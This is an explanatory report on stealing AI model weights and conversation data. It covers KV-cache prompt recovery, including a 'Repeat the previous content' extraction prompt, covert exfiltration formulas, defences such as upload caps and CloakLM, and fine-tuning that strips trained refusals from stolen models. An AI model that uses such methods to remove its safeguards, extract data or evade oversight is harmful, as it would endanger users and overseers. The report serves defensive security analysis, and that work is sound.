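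The flaw has a severity score of 9.1 out of 10. Cyera estimates that about 300,000 Ollama servers can be reached from the internet, and The Hacker News writes that the flaw "likely impacts over 300,000 servers". Both figures are estimates of how many servers were exposed, not how many lost data. Red Hat points out that Ollama accepts connections only from its own machine unless someone changes the settings, so the danger depends on how each operator has set it up. Version 0.17.1 fixed the flaw.

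In 2024 Tyler Sorensen and Heidy Khlaaf published LeftoverLocals, an attack that recovered parts of a language model's responses from a graphics processor's local memory, a small working area on the chip. Jain and colleagues group it with attacks that depend on poor separation between users or on hardware that does not fully clear its memory between jobs, so that the next program can read what the last one left behind. Local memory is far too small to hold a large model, so the main risk is to users' conversations.

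Credentials are the easiest of these losses to repair. A company uses a signing key to prove that a piece of software or a login comes from it. An attacker with a leaked key can do a lot of damage by impersonating the company, but the company can issue a new key and have its systems reject the old one. It can't revoke stolen weights this way, because the model runs on the thief's computer without connecting to the company's systems and keeps working after the company releases a new version. The company can't take back leaked conversations either, but the same is true of stolen emails or medical records.

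### Recovering prompts from a KV cache

Luo and colleagues show that someone with a leaked KV cache and the model's weights can recover the text of the conversation. The cache consists of lists of numbers, and each entry corresponds to one token of the conversation. They also report that operators almost always leave the cache unencrypted, both in storage and when sending it between machines, because encrypting several gigabytes would slow the service down too much.

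Their simplest attack reverses the model's arithmetic. In the first layer, the model multiplies the numbers that represent a token, x, by a table of weights, W, to get the token's value entry, v. An attacker who knows v and W can undo the multiplication:

v = W × x, so x = W⁻¹ × v

The result identifies the token, but this works only if W is square and has an inverse, as in the original LLaMA-7B. Many newer models use smaller entries to save memory, so several different inputs could have produced the same v. In later layers, the entries also contain information from the surrounding text, so undoing the multiplication there does not directly reveal a token.

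A second attack avoids both problems by guessing. The attacker runs a copy of the model on a possible first token and compares the resulting cache entry with the leaked one. If the two are close enough, the attacker keeps that token and guesses the next one. Starting with the tokens to which the model assigns the highest probability saves a lot of time.

The attack is practical because the attacker can check each token separately. A model may have a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens. For a passage of 16 tokens, that means at most:

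16 × 100,000 = 1,600,000 guesses

If the attacker could only check all 16 at once, there would be 100,000¹⁶ possibilities, or 1 followed by 80 zeros. Luo and colleagues use this comparison to argue that timing attacks are much weaker. In a timing attack, an ordinary customer tries to infer from the service's response times whether another user has recently sent the same text. Some researchers take attacks by ordinary customers more seriously. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) describes one, PromptPeek, that reconstructs other users' prompts from changes in the order a service handles requests.

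In the third attack, the attacker loads the stolen cache into a copy of the model and adds an instruction such as "Repeat the previous content". The model then reproduces some or all of the conversation.

A cache can even carry traces of text that it does not cover. *KV-Repurpose* (2026), which describes a system that reuses caches, reports saving the cache for one passage and leaving out the text before it, which contained a person's name. The model could sometimes still produce the name. The paper mentions this in an appendix and does not study it further, but it led the researchers to keep personal details out of the prompts they used to make caches.

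#### An attempt to disguise the cache

Luo and colleagues proposed a defence, KV-Cloak, which scrambles the cache with secret calculations and shuffles the entries in each block into a new random order. They reported that it made all three attacks no better than guessing and in most cases slowed the model by less than 1 percent.

Yi, Cheng and colleagues (2026) have since broken KV-Cloak in *When Shuffling Fails*. An attacker who is also a customer can send a prompt that repeats a single token. All the entries in a block are then identical, so shuffling them changes nothing, even though a block of 16 entries has about 21 trillion possible orders. Only a marker that KV-Cloak adds to one entry still moves, which leaves 16 distinguishable results. By comparing them, the attacker can work out the secret calculations and then unscramble other customers' blocks for as long as the service keeps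 the same secrets.

In tests on 3,000 real prompts, the attack on KV-Cloak recovered all the tokens in every block when the models ran on graphics processors. It does not recover their order, but a language model can often supply it, and on about 600 of the prompts the reconstructions came very close to the original meaning. The tokens alone can also reveal sensitive values. Given 100 possible passwords, card numbers or similar values, the attack picked the right one 97.5 percent of the time. The attacker must already be able to read the stored cache. Yi and colleagues also found that changing KV-Cloak's secrets often enough prevents the attack from carrying over to other requests. KV-Cloak's developers have confirmed the weakness. Yi and colleagues recommend replacing KV-Cloak with proper encryption, and have built a version that works with the vLLM engine.

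An intruder with a full dump of main memory usually doesn't need these attacks, because the dump contains the prompts as readable text. The attacks matter more when the operator moves the cache to separate storage or another machine, where someone may be able to read it without access to the server. They also require the model's weights, so for a private model the attacker would have to be the operator or have stolen the weights. A thief who already has the weights can therefore recover more from a leaked cache than an attacker without them.

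### What confidential computing adds

Confidential computing is meant to prevent the kind of memory dump that AiP and Zen rely on. Jain and colleagues explain that on NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell chips, it encrypts data moving between the main processor and the graphics processor, and shuts out the cloud company's management software. An intruder who took over that software should not be able to dump the model.

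The weights in graphics memory are still unencrypted, however. The chip controls which software may read them, but Jain and colleagues argue that someone who can attach equipment to the hardware, or tamper with its built-in software, could bypass this control. They do not demonstrate such an attack, but it is reasonable to treat a locked and guarded building as part of the defence.

An intruder may also be inside the protected area. Someone who exploits a flaw in the inference server, like the ones in Triton, runs code with the server's permissions. Confidential computing keeps outsiders from reading the server's memory, but does little against malicious code running in the server.

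The protected area covers the links between graphics processors within one group but not the ordinary network between racks, and a single older machine in the group breaks that protection. Luo and colleagues add that operators who use confidential computing often deliberately keep the KV cache outside it, because the protected area lacks the room or speed. The conversations in the cache may then be less well protected than the weights.

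Confidential computing also adds around 10 to 20 percent to response times, according to earlier measurements that Jain and colleagues cite. They believe most AI services run without it. A company with valuable private weights may well find the delay worth accepting, as long as it doesn't expect confidential computing to stop every kind of theft.

### Scrambling the layout of memory

CloakLM, software by Jain and colleagues, is a lighter-weight defence that can work alongside confidential computing. It is meant to protect against attackers who can read graphics memory, or the data travelling to it, from outside the server's own software, for example through a device plugged into the machine. These attackers see the raw numbers but not the records in main memory that AiP uses to interpret them. They can usually manage without those records, because frameworks store each layer in one long stretch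 and load the layers in order, so attackers can guess the structure from the layout.

CloakLM loads the layers in a random order and scatters each one across graphics memory in small pieces. CloakLM also fills the connection between the main processor and the graphics processor with harmless traffic while the model loads. This increased the time needed to copy 48 GB from about 45 seconds to more than eight minutes.

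The team then tried to reconstruct models from dumps of graphics memory, assuming an attacker who knew the model's architecture and had one correct answer to check against. They recovered up to 11 GB of a Llama model in about eight hours without CloakLM, but could not recover even a 64 MB piece in the same time when CloakLM was used. They also tested a separate attack that listens to the connection, simulating the listening device in software. In that test, CloakLM reduced the accuracy of the stolen model, a simple yes-or-no classifier, from about 90 percent to about 50 percent, which is no better than chance.

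In these tests, protection added about one second per gigabyte to loading time, and users would not have noticed any difference in the speed of answers.

CloakLM defeats attacks designed for an orderly layout, but the results do not show how it would fare against an attacker who expected the scrambling. The reconstruction attempts tried pieces in different orders, which quickly becomes hopeless as the number of pieces grows. A more careful attacker might look for pieces whose contents seem to belong together. This could be fairly easy if the stolen model were a lightly fine-tuned version of a public one, since many pieces would closely resemble pieces of the original. Jain and colleagues accept that determined attackers may find a way through, and say they aim to make theft harder.

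CloakLM also assumes that the server's operating system is secure. The server has to keep a record of where each piece of the model is in order to run it. An intruder who controls the operating system can read that record, and CloakLM would not stop them from taking the two dumps that AiP needs.

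## Are model weights too large to steal?

The size of model weights gives them some protection, but less than one might expect. A thief with a fast, unrestricted connection can copy a very large model out of a data centre in under an hour. If the thief has to hide the transfer in the service's normal traffic, it could take from a few minutes to many years, depending on how much data the service sends out and how far the thief can compress the weights. An employee who copies the weights to a portable drive doesn't need to send them over the network at all.

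Size is the only thing that makes weights harder to steal than customer records. RAND expects copying a leading model to be easier to monitor or prevent because its weights take up terabytes. But it also notes that a commercial model has to be available online, which limits how far its owner can isolate it.

### On an unrestricted connection

The time a transfer takes is the size of the file divided by the speed of the connection. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, work with a model of 1.8 trillion parameters, which they chose to resemble OpenAI's GPT-4. At 16 bits (two bytes) per parameter it takes up 3.6 TB, or 28.8 trillion bits. A connection that carries 10 gigabits per second, which is nothing unusual in a data centre, would move it in:

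28,800,000,000,000 bits ÷ 10,000,000,000 bits per second = 2,880 seconds, or 48 minutes

Storage and other traffic usually make real transfers somewhat slower. But if the owner already stores the model at half a byte per parameter, the time falls to 12 minutes. The 9.82 GB that intruders took from SK Telecom would transfer in about eight seconds.

The weights therefore take several hundred times longer to transfer than a large customer database, but many companies would struggle to notice and stop a transfer within 48 minutes. Thieves also move this much data in ordinary breaches. The people who broke into Mercor allegedly took about 4 TB.

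Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) distinguish thefts by speed in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*. A fast theft is over before staff can step in, one that takes days or weeks gives them a chance to stop it, and one that takes months or years may deliver a model that is no longer worth much. A thief can also take a different ten-thousandth of the weights from each of 10,000 servers. For the 3.6 TB model, that is 360 MB per server, which might not stand out, so the owner has to monitor the total data leaving the site.

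### When the thief has to hide the transfer

Brown and colleagues consider a more careful owner, who allows the servers only as much bandwidth as customers need and inspects everything that leaves. The intruder already controls a server and can read the weights. To get them out, the intruder opens a large number of customer accounts and sends the weights to them disguised as the model's normal output. The time this takes is:

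days needed = size × compression ÷ (traffic per account per day × number of accounts × share of traffic usable unnoticed)

Compression here means the fraction of the original size that remains, so it is 1/32 for a file 32 times smaller. The chance of finishing before the owner notices is:

chance of success = (1 − daily chance of detection) to the power of the days needed

They assume that the thief has 200,000 accounts, or 0.2 percent of a service's 100 million daily users, and can use a tenth of the traffic to those accounts. The owner has a 0.1 percent chance of noticing on any given day. If an average customer receives ten pages of text a day, or 240,000 bits, the thief can move:

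240,000 × 200,000 × 0.1 = 4,800,000,000 bits per day

That is about 600 MB. At this rate, stealing the full model would take 6,000 days, more than 16 years, and the thief would have about a 0.2 percent chance of going unnoticed for that long. Compressing the weights 32-fold reduces the time to about 188 days and raises that chance to 83 percent. The SK Telecom data would take about 16 days without compression.

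Services that send images, speech or video give the thief far more traffic to hide in. These results follow from the same formula and assumptions:

| What an average customer receives each day | Full-size model (chance of success) | Compressed 32-fold (chance of success) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 6,000 days (0.2%) | 188 days (83%) |
| The text and one image | 118 days (89%) | 3.7 days (99.6%) |
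| The text, the image and 30 minutes of speech | 5.9 days (99.4%) | 4.5 hours (over 99.9%) |
| All of these and 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours (over 99.9%) | 7 minutes (over 99.9%) |

Adding one image a day shortens the theft 51-fold, more than the compression does. The video row describes a use of AI that Brown and colleagues call hypothetical.

These are order-of-magnitude estimates, and some of the assumptions favor the thief. A 0.1 percent daily chance of detection means an owner would take about 1,000 days on average to notice an intruder who controls a server and 200,000 accounts. If the daily chance were 1 percent, the compressed text-only theft would succeed 15 percent of the time instead of 83 percent. The compressed theft with images would still succeed 96 percent of the time, because it takes less than four days.

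The time needed also depends heavily on the number of accounts. With 2,000 accounts, the compressed text-only theft would take about 51 years. During a slow theft, the owner might update the model, leaving the thief with parts of two different models.

Brown and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out two things that would help the owner. A thief who sends more data is probably easier to notice, and someone might also notice the computing power used to compress the weights on the owner's machines.

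### How small the file can get

The 32-fold figure is an assumption. It means storing half a bit per parameter instead of 16, which goes slightly beyond the most extreme compression that Brown and colleagues tested on a model's answers.

Owners also compress their models, but they need the result to run quickly, and the usual methods keep good quality only down to about a quarter of the original size. A thief can accept a file that needs unpacking and further training before it works. Brown and colleagues tested a method that replaces each small group of weights with the closest match from a list of typical patterns. They then unpacked the file and fine-tuned the model to recover quality lost in compression.

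They measured the results with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which random guessing scores about 25 percent:

| Model | Bits per parameter | Times smaller | MMLU score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 (original) | 1 | 56.5 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 2.03 | 7.9 | 55.5 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 1.15 | 13.9 | 54.9 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.58 | 27.6 | 48.4 |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 (original) | 1 | 70.5 |
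| Qwen2-7B | 3.01 | 5.3 | 65.5 |
| Qwen2-7B | 2.26 | 7.1 | 61.2 |
| Qwen2-7B | 1.5 | 10.7 | 48.5 |

The best result is for Qwen2-1.5B, a small open-weight model, which lost only 1.6 points when compressed to 1.15 bits per parameter. Brown and colleagues describe this as 16-fold compression, though going from 16 bits to 1.15 is closer to 14-fold. Models compressed to that size with AQLM, a leading compression method for models in normal use, did no better than guessing. A model with random weights scored only 25.6 percent after the same repair training, so the training did not supply the knowledge.

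MMLU probably understates the damage. The compressed model was worse at predicting ordinary web text, typically giving the correct next token a probability about a third lower than before.

Qwen2-7B did much worse. At 1.5 bits per parameter, its score fell from 70.5 to 48.5, below the 56.5 of the unmodified 1.5B model. By this measure, a thief would have done better to steal the smaller model. The team used 50 million tokens for the repair training, compared with 1 billion for Qwen2-1.5B, which may explain some of the difference. A thief could use more, since even 1 billion tokens is about one seven-thousandth of Qwen2's original training data.

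The paper's summary claims compression of up to 100-fold, based on a different kind of evidence. The team compressed Llama-3-70B, a model with 70 billion parameters, to as little as 0.1 bits per parameter, or 160-fold, and found very little error when they compared the unpacked weights with the originals. They lacked the resources to fully evaluate the Llama 3 models, so the experiment doesn't show whether the unpacked model could still answer questions. An earlier version of the work, Brown and Mazeika's *How Does LLM Compression Affect Weight Exfiltration Attacks?*, claimed only up to 16-fold compression.

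Brown and colleagues suspect from the error measurements that larger models are easier to compress. If so, size protects the largest models less than the number of terabytes suggests. The Qwen2 results suggest the opposite, but they are hard to compare because the models received unequal repair training.

The exact compression ratio matters more for a text-only service than for one with images. With 14-fold compression, the text-only theft takes about 431 days and succeeds 65 percent of the time. With images, it takes about eight and a half days, and would still take only 22 days with the fivefold compression of Qwen2-7B. All these ratios are relative to 16 bits per parameter, so a thief gains less from compressing a model that the owner already stores in a smaller format.

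An owner can also try to make the weights harder to compress. When Brown and colleagues trained a model to do this, its weights became only 3 to 10 percent harder to compress, which would add less than three weeks to a theft of 188 days. They also looked at rearranging the weights at regular intervals, without changing the model's answers, so that pieces stolen at different times would not fit together. They could undo this fairly easily for a single layer, but undoing it for a whole model was much harder.

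### Limits on outgoing traffic

An owner can cap how much data leaves the machines that hold the weights. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed this in February 2024 in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*. Even an intruder with complete control of the servers could not send out more than the cap allows. Ideally, the servers would send out less data over the model's whole working life than the weights take up, so nobody could steal them over the network.

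Greenblatt gave about a 25 percent chance that caps could cheaply rule out any theft except a physical one. He gave about a 60 percent chance that caps, together with compression of the model's output, would be a useful defence. These are informal guesses, and he said he was not a security expert.

The cap cannot be lower than the traffic that customers need. *Text compression can help secure model weights* (Rinberg, 2026) estimates that OpenAI produces about 1 TB of text a day and that a leading model takes up about 1 TB. A cap at that level would delay a thief by about a day. A reader's reply put both figures between 1 and 10 TB for a single data centre, so the theft could take anywhere from a few hours to ten days. By Rinberg's figures, a year's text is several hundred times the size of the model, so Greenblatt's ideal looks out of reach for a popular service unless the owner can shrink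 the text enormously.

A cap mainly rules out the 48-minute theft. A thief could not use the whole allowance for long, because customers would stop getting answers. But the cap has to leave room for the busiest hours, so a thief could use the spare capacity at other times. A patient thief might never come near the cap. In Brown and colleagues' text-only example, the thief moves 600 MB a day, while the service's 100 million customers receive about 3 TB.

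#### Compressing the replies

The owner can lower the cap on outgoing data by compressing replies before they leave the protected machines and unpacking them outside. On two collections of real chatbot conversations, Rinberg and his co-authors compressed the text to about 9 percent of its size without losing any of it. That would stretch a one-day theft to about 11 days. If the thief could compress the weights 14-fold, the theft would take less than a day again.

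Having the model rewrite its answers to mathematics and programming problems as briefly as possible cut them to about 3 percent of their original size. At that size, stealing the weights would take about 33 days, but the customer no longer gets the original wording. In a more extreme method, a small model outside the protected area sends the large one ten yes-or-no questions and uses the replies to correct its own answer. Almost no data leaves the protected area, but on the harder tests the method closed only 7 to 38 percent of the gap between the two models. Rinberg's post says the method is not ready for use.

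#### Who bears the cost

Caps also hinder people with good reasons to move data. Researchers who use a model heavily may need to send out large amounts of output, so Redwood Research proposes that they work on machines next to the data centre, with a separate limit on what leaves the site. Intermediate reasoning and rejected drafts would normally stay inside.

Customers who want images or video need a much higher cap than those who only read text. Brown and colleagues suggest keeping the language model on separate machines from the systems that generate speech and images. The language model's cap would then only have to cover text, so stealing its weights could again take as long as the first row of the table of transfer times shows. Separating the machines is less useful if one model produces everything.

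#### Checking what leaves

An owner can slow a theft further by checking the model's replies. Rinberg and colleagues, one of whom works at Anthropic, rerun a sample of requests on a separate, trusted server and look for differences that normal variation doesn't explain. In tests on an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters, they estimated that a thief who wanted to avoid detection could use less than 0.5 percent of the traffic to carry stolen data. For a 1 TB model and about 1 TB of traffic a day, that limit would extend the theft from about one day to more than 200.

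If the usable share in Brown and colleagues' formula fell from 10 percent to 0.5 percent, the compressed text-only theft would take about ten years instead of 188 days. The comparison is rough because the two teams made different assumptions. Checking can reduce how much leaks this way but can't stop it entirely, because a server has to answer its users. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) warn in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* that small secrets could still get out.

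### What Anthropic says it has deployed

In May 2025 Anthropic announced "preliminary" limits on outgoing bandwidth as part of its stronger protections for Claude Opus 4. It expected to tighten them until stealing the weights unnoticed would be very difficult, "even if an attacker has otherwise significantly compromised our systems". Setting the limits also forced the company to work out how data was leaving its systems, which helped it detect and respond to other problems. The announcement doesn't give the limits, so an outsider cannot put them into the formula.

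Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 says that the limits make stealing "multi-terabyte" weights slower and easier to detect. A second employee must also approve access to the weights, and technical restrictions are meant to stop anyone from writing them to cloud storage outside the company's control. The storage restrictions matter because a copy between two cloud accounts might never cross the capped connection.

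The bandwidth limits were still in place in August 2026, according to a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic's report lists them among ten controls, but the company withheld its caveats about six of the ten and did not say which six. So readers cannot tell whether the limits have known weaknesses.

### Carrying the weights out

Karvonen (2024), in *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration*, points out that weights can leave a data centre over the internet or physically, for example on a hard drive. Brown and colleagues exclude the physical route by assuming that the thief is not an insider who can plug in a USB drive. The model's size would hardly hinder such an insider. A 4 TB portable drive fits in a pocket and can hold the full 3.6 TB model uncompressed. Copying it at one gigabyte per second would take an hour.

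Greenblatt proposes searching and scanning everyone who leaves the data centre and having staff work in groups of five, watching one another. He accepts that a storage device without metal might still get through. The SL5 draft has similar rules, but a developer that rents its computers cannot easily impose them on the company that owns the building.

Anthropic offers its models through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. An online post, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argues that the company's promise to withstand corporate espionage must therefore cover espionage teams at those three companies. If that is right, the weights are at most as safe as the clouds' protection against insiders and physical access. The argument is about who could reach the machines, and is not evidence that anyone at those companies has tried to take the weights.

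Anthropic also says that its protections are not designed to stop "sophisticated insiders", which it defines as people who have standing access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access. This definition has little to do with skill, and it covers the employees best placed to copy a model. Requiring a second person's approval makes it harder for an insider to act alone, but two could still work together.

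RAND counts one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The models were Meta's LLaMA and one from Mistral, a French developer. Whoever leaked LLaMA did not have to get the weights past Meta's defences, because researchers outside the company already had them.

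## What can a thief do with a working copy?

A thief with a working copy of a model can use it much as its owner does, and can also use it for things the owner's service would have blocked. Unlike a copied document, which is worth only as much as the information in it, a copied model keeps producing new work, such as answers to questions nobody had asked before the theft. The main limit is the cost of the computers that run it, which a criminal group could afford even for a very large model.

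According to RAND, a thief who has the weights needs only two other things, computing power and the model's architecture. RAND considers the architecture harder to protect than the weights, because it is a small amount of information that many employees have to know. A thief might also be able to work it out from the weights.

### What the copy lacks

Hadley (2026) points out in *Guardrails Under Test*, a commentary on terrorists' use of AI, that nobody can recall an open-weight model once others have downloaded it. An owner can't recall a stolen copy either, and the copy comes without the controls that the owner's service placed around the model.

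| What the owner's service provides | What changes with a stolen copy |
|---|---|
| Account checks | Anyone who has the file can use the model anonymously |
| Usage monitoring | The owner sees no prompts or answers, so cannot spot misuse |
| Filters on inputs and outputs | These are usually separate programs, and the thief can leave them out |
| Rate limits | Only the thief's hardware limits how much the model produces |
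| Power to withdraw access | The owner has no account to close |
| Power to replace a faulty version | The thief keeps the old version, including any fault that makes it easier to misuse |

A stolen copy lacks the web search and other tools that often come with hosted models, so the thief would have to replace them. The copy also does not improve when the owner releases a better version.

### Safeguards inside the weights

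The refusals that a developer trains into a model are part of the weights, so they come with the copy. CAISI, the US government centre that tests AI models, calls these refusals model-level safeguards. It uses the term system-level safeguards for protections in the surrounding service, such as programs that screen requests about weapons or hacking.

A model's safeguards can have gaps even before anyone tampers with them. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from a Chinese company, refused most of 30 hacking requests that had an openly malicious purpose. But it refused none of ten tasks that involved building a working exploit (a program that takes advantage of a software flaw) when the request did not mention bad intent.

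Security researchers also build exploits, so a request for one is not proof of bad intent. A service can consider who the customer is and what else they have asked for, but a stolen copy has only the text the thief chooses to give it.

### Why further training can undo a refusal

A language model acquires most of its knowledge during pretraining, a long first stage of training on an enormous collection of text. Developers then train it to refuse harmful requests in a much shorter stage, which mainly changes how it responds and leaves most of the knowledge in place. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier research that describes such training as a "wrapper" around abilities the model still has. Someone with the weights can train the model a little more to stop refusing.

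Before publishing its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI trained a near-final version to comply with unsafe requests. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model's refusal rate fell to nearly 0 percent and that it kept its ability on tests such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

The team then tried to make the model as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They assumed an attacker with skilled staff and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. They do not give a separate cost for removing the refusals, which was probably a small part of the work. The biology scores rose considerably, partly because the model no longer refused. The hacking scores hardly changed, because the original model had never refused those tests.

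Much cheaper tampering can make smaller models comply with harmful requests. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters against nine kinds of tampering, trying 40 settings for each pairing of model and tampering method. They scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more compliant, specific and convincing answers. They counted a result only if the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one kind of tampering.

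The limit on lost ability matters because careless tampering can ruin a model. Without the limit, one model's MMLU-Pro score fell from 59 to 18 percent, and its harmful answers would probably have been much less useful. Training on harmless data also weakened refusals somewhat, so a company can accidentally weaken its own model's refusals.

Larger models were no more resistant in a few preliminary tests. After training on only 64 examples, a model with 32 billion parameters reached a harmfulness score of 0.86 and one with 70 billion reached 0.93. Young (2026) found in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* that newer open-weight models were not consistently harder to strip of refusals than their predecessors. At the sizes tested, removing refusals takes only one graphics processor.

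A stolen frontier model would need more hardware. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) describes software for measuring what models can do without their safeguards. Its developers could not remove the safeguards from a Llama model with 405 billion parameters on eight H100 processors without modifying the software, probably because of memory limits. The model takes up 810 GB at two bytes per parameter, and eight H100s have 640 GB in total. Size is at most a temporary obstacle, since the developers expect that support for smaller number formats could extend the method to models with more than a trillion parameters.

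### Attempts at tamper-resistant training

Researchers have tried to train models so that their refusals survive tampering. Hossain and colleagues applied seven such training methods to three models with about 8 billion parameters each. Four methods made almost no difference on the two models that already had safety or instruction training. Two badly damaged the Llama models, cutting their MMLU-Pro scores from around 40 percent to below 10, and the models still gave harmful answers. The remaining method, TAR, lowered the average harmfulness score from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and did not lower it on the other two.

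Several of the methods' developers had a weaker attacker than a thief in mind. When Hossain and colleagues tuned the defences and limited the attacker to 64 training steps and mostly harmless data, one method cut a model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. This could be useful to a company that lets customers fine-tune its models under supervision, but a thief has no reason to stop after 64 steps.

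Defences can also fail because they were designed for a different attack. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) found that models designed to resist fine-tuning were vulnerable to two simpler methods that involve no fine-tuning. The paper proposes adding one of these methods to the safety training, which made both that attack and fine-tuning less successful.

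The most encouraging results come from leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model. O'Brien and colleagues removed biology documents that could help someone cause harm, along with much harmless biology, and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Their strictest filter removed 8 to 9 percent of the documents. The models' other abilities did not suffer, and they resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on the missing subject, whereas earlier defences typically fail within several hundred.

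That fine-tuning used 300 million tokens, about one eighteen-hundredth of the original training text, so a well-funded thief could fine-tune on much more. The filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it with the question. None of the defences tested could stop an attacker who both supplied such information and fine-tuned the model.

Light filtering may achieve very little. OpenAI roughly halved several of the biology datasets for gpt-oss, and Wallace and colleagues saw no effect on its biology scores. Filtering is also harder to apply to hacking, because a model needs much of the same knowledge to write and repair software, which many customers pay for.

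### What it takes to run a stolen 1 TB model

The weights of a 1 TB model fit on six graphics processors with 192 GB of memory each, but a server with eight is more practical because it leaves room for conversations:

8 × 192 GB = 1,536 GB, of which the weights take up 1,000 GB

Suppose each processor rents for $5 an hour. Prices vary with the provider, the chip and the length of the contract, so this is only an assumption, but it is easy to replace with another. The server then costs:

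8 × $5 × 24 hours = $960 per day, or about $350,000 per year

If the owner stored the model in a format half the size, four processors would be enough and the cost would fall to $480 per day.

How much text the thief gets for this money depends on the model's design and the engine that runs it. If the server writes 1,000 tokens per second across all its conversations, it produces 86.4 million tokens a day, or roughly 65 million words, at about 1.1 cents per thousand tokens. RAND's 2024 estimate was less than half a cent, so the assumptions here don't greatly understate the thief's costs.

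RAND expects an amateur to spend at most $1,000 on one operation, enough to rent the server for about 25 hours. A criminal syndicate with $1 million could rent it for almost three years. Getting the hardware is therefore easier than stealing the weights.

Competing with the owner's service would take far more hardware. The server could supply about 11,500 people with ten pages of text each per day. A service with 100 million daily users would need around 8,700 such servers, or nearly 70,000 processors. A thief could run a private tool or a small black-market service, but only a large company or a government could afford to offer the model at that scale.

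Renting processors does not require special access. CAISI downloaded the weights of GLM-5.2 and ran them on rented cloud servers, which is roughly what a thief would do with a stolen model. A thief who did not want to put the stolen file on a rental company's servers would have to buy the machines, which costs much more upfront.

### What followed earlier leaks

Four leaks show how quickly copies can spread. They are less useful for judging the harm a theft would cause today, because the models were much weaker than current ones and only one of the leaks began with an intrusion.

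#### Image models in 2022

The best-documented harm involves the image generator Stable Diffusion. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 314* records that someone reportedly leaked the model on the 4chan forum in August 2022, before its official release, and that users made fake pornographic images of celebrities with it. But its developer was about to publish the weights anyway, so the leak probably made this harm happen only slightly sooner.

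In October 2022 intruders broke into NovelAI, a company that sells AI-generated stories and images, and its source code leaked. The evidence that its trained models also leaked is less direct. Seven months after the breach, an anonymous user called stopleakedmodel (2023) complained on the Hugging Face page of another user's image model. The user wrote that NovelAI's models had leaked after someone broke into the company's code repositories, and that people were distributing pirated copies.

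The takedown requests archived by GitHub (2022), the code-sharing site, include one about NovelAI dated 30 November, nearly eight weeks after the breach, so the company was apparently still trying to remove copies. The reported harm is piracy. These records do not show how many people used the models or what they made.

#### LLaMA in 2023

According to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*, LLaMA leaked about a week after Meta began taking requests for access. Someone posted a file-sharing link on 4chan on 3 March 2023. gHacks' *Brace for impact* quotes a user who was running the smallest version the next day in about 22 GB of graphics memory, which a single high-end gaming card can provide.

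Fortune (2023) reported that anyone could download the leaked LLaMA model, alter it and use it as they liked. Critics of open AI research thought this invited misuse, while its supporters hoped the leak would push developers to add safeguards. gHacks warned of personalised spam and phishing. These were predictions, and the reports describe no crime committed with LLaMA.

#### Miqu in 2024

Around 28 January 2024, a user posted a language model called Miqu on Hugging Face, and a link appeared on 4chan the same day. VentureBeat reports that within a few days users had tested the model and one had converted it from its compressed format to a larger one. The conversion could not restore detail lost in compression, but it made the model easier to fine-tune. The Decoder, a technology news site, wrote that Miqu matched or beat Mistral's best open model on most tests.

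Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that Miqu was an old Mistral model, built on Meta's Llama 2, and that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access had leaked it. He suggested in a comment that the poster might credit Mistral, but did not demand that Hugging Face remove the model. His relaxed response suggests that Mistral did not expect much damage, perhaps because it already had better models.

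### How much danger a stolen model adds

People disagree about whether the theft of a frontier model would make misuse much worse. Some think it would give dangerous abilities to people who lacked them, while others think open-weight models already provide most of what a thief would gain. The answer depends on what the thief wants to do, and the evidence is much better for hacking than for biology.

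#### Hacking

The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with leading US models whose owners keep the weights private. UK AISI is the British government's AI Security Institute. TechInformed reports that Moonshot has since released Kimi K3's weights.

One test, ExploitBench, involves 41 flaws in V8, a component of the Chrome browser. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the US models' average score. The other test, a simulated attack on a company network, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

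| Result | Kimi K3 | Leading private US models |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 76.2% on average |
| Flaws turned into the power to run any code | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Steps completed in the simulated attack | 17 of 32 on average | 28.5 of 32 on average |
| Simulated attacks completed | 1 of 10 | 6 and 7 of 10 for the two best |

The testers had switched off the US models' system-level safeguards, so the results are a fair guide to what a thief would get. The difference is greatest in running arbitrary code on the target, which often lets an attacker take over the machine. The US models managed this for about half the flaws and Kimi K3 for none. A stolen US model would therefore greatly help someone trying to break into well-defended software.

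Someone with easier targets would gain less from a stolen model. Kimi K3's one success shows that a model anyone can download can sometimes attack a small, poorly defended network by itself once it has a way in. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The simulated network had no defenders, and the testers did not penalise the model for setting off alarms, so a real attack would be harder.

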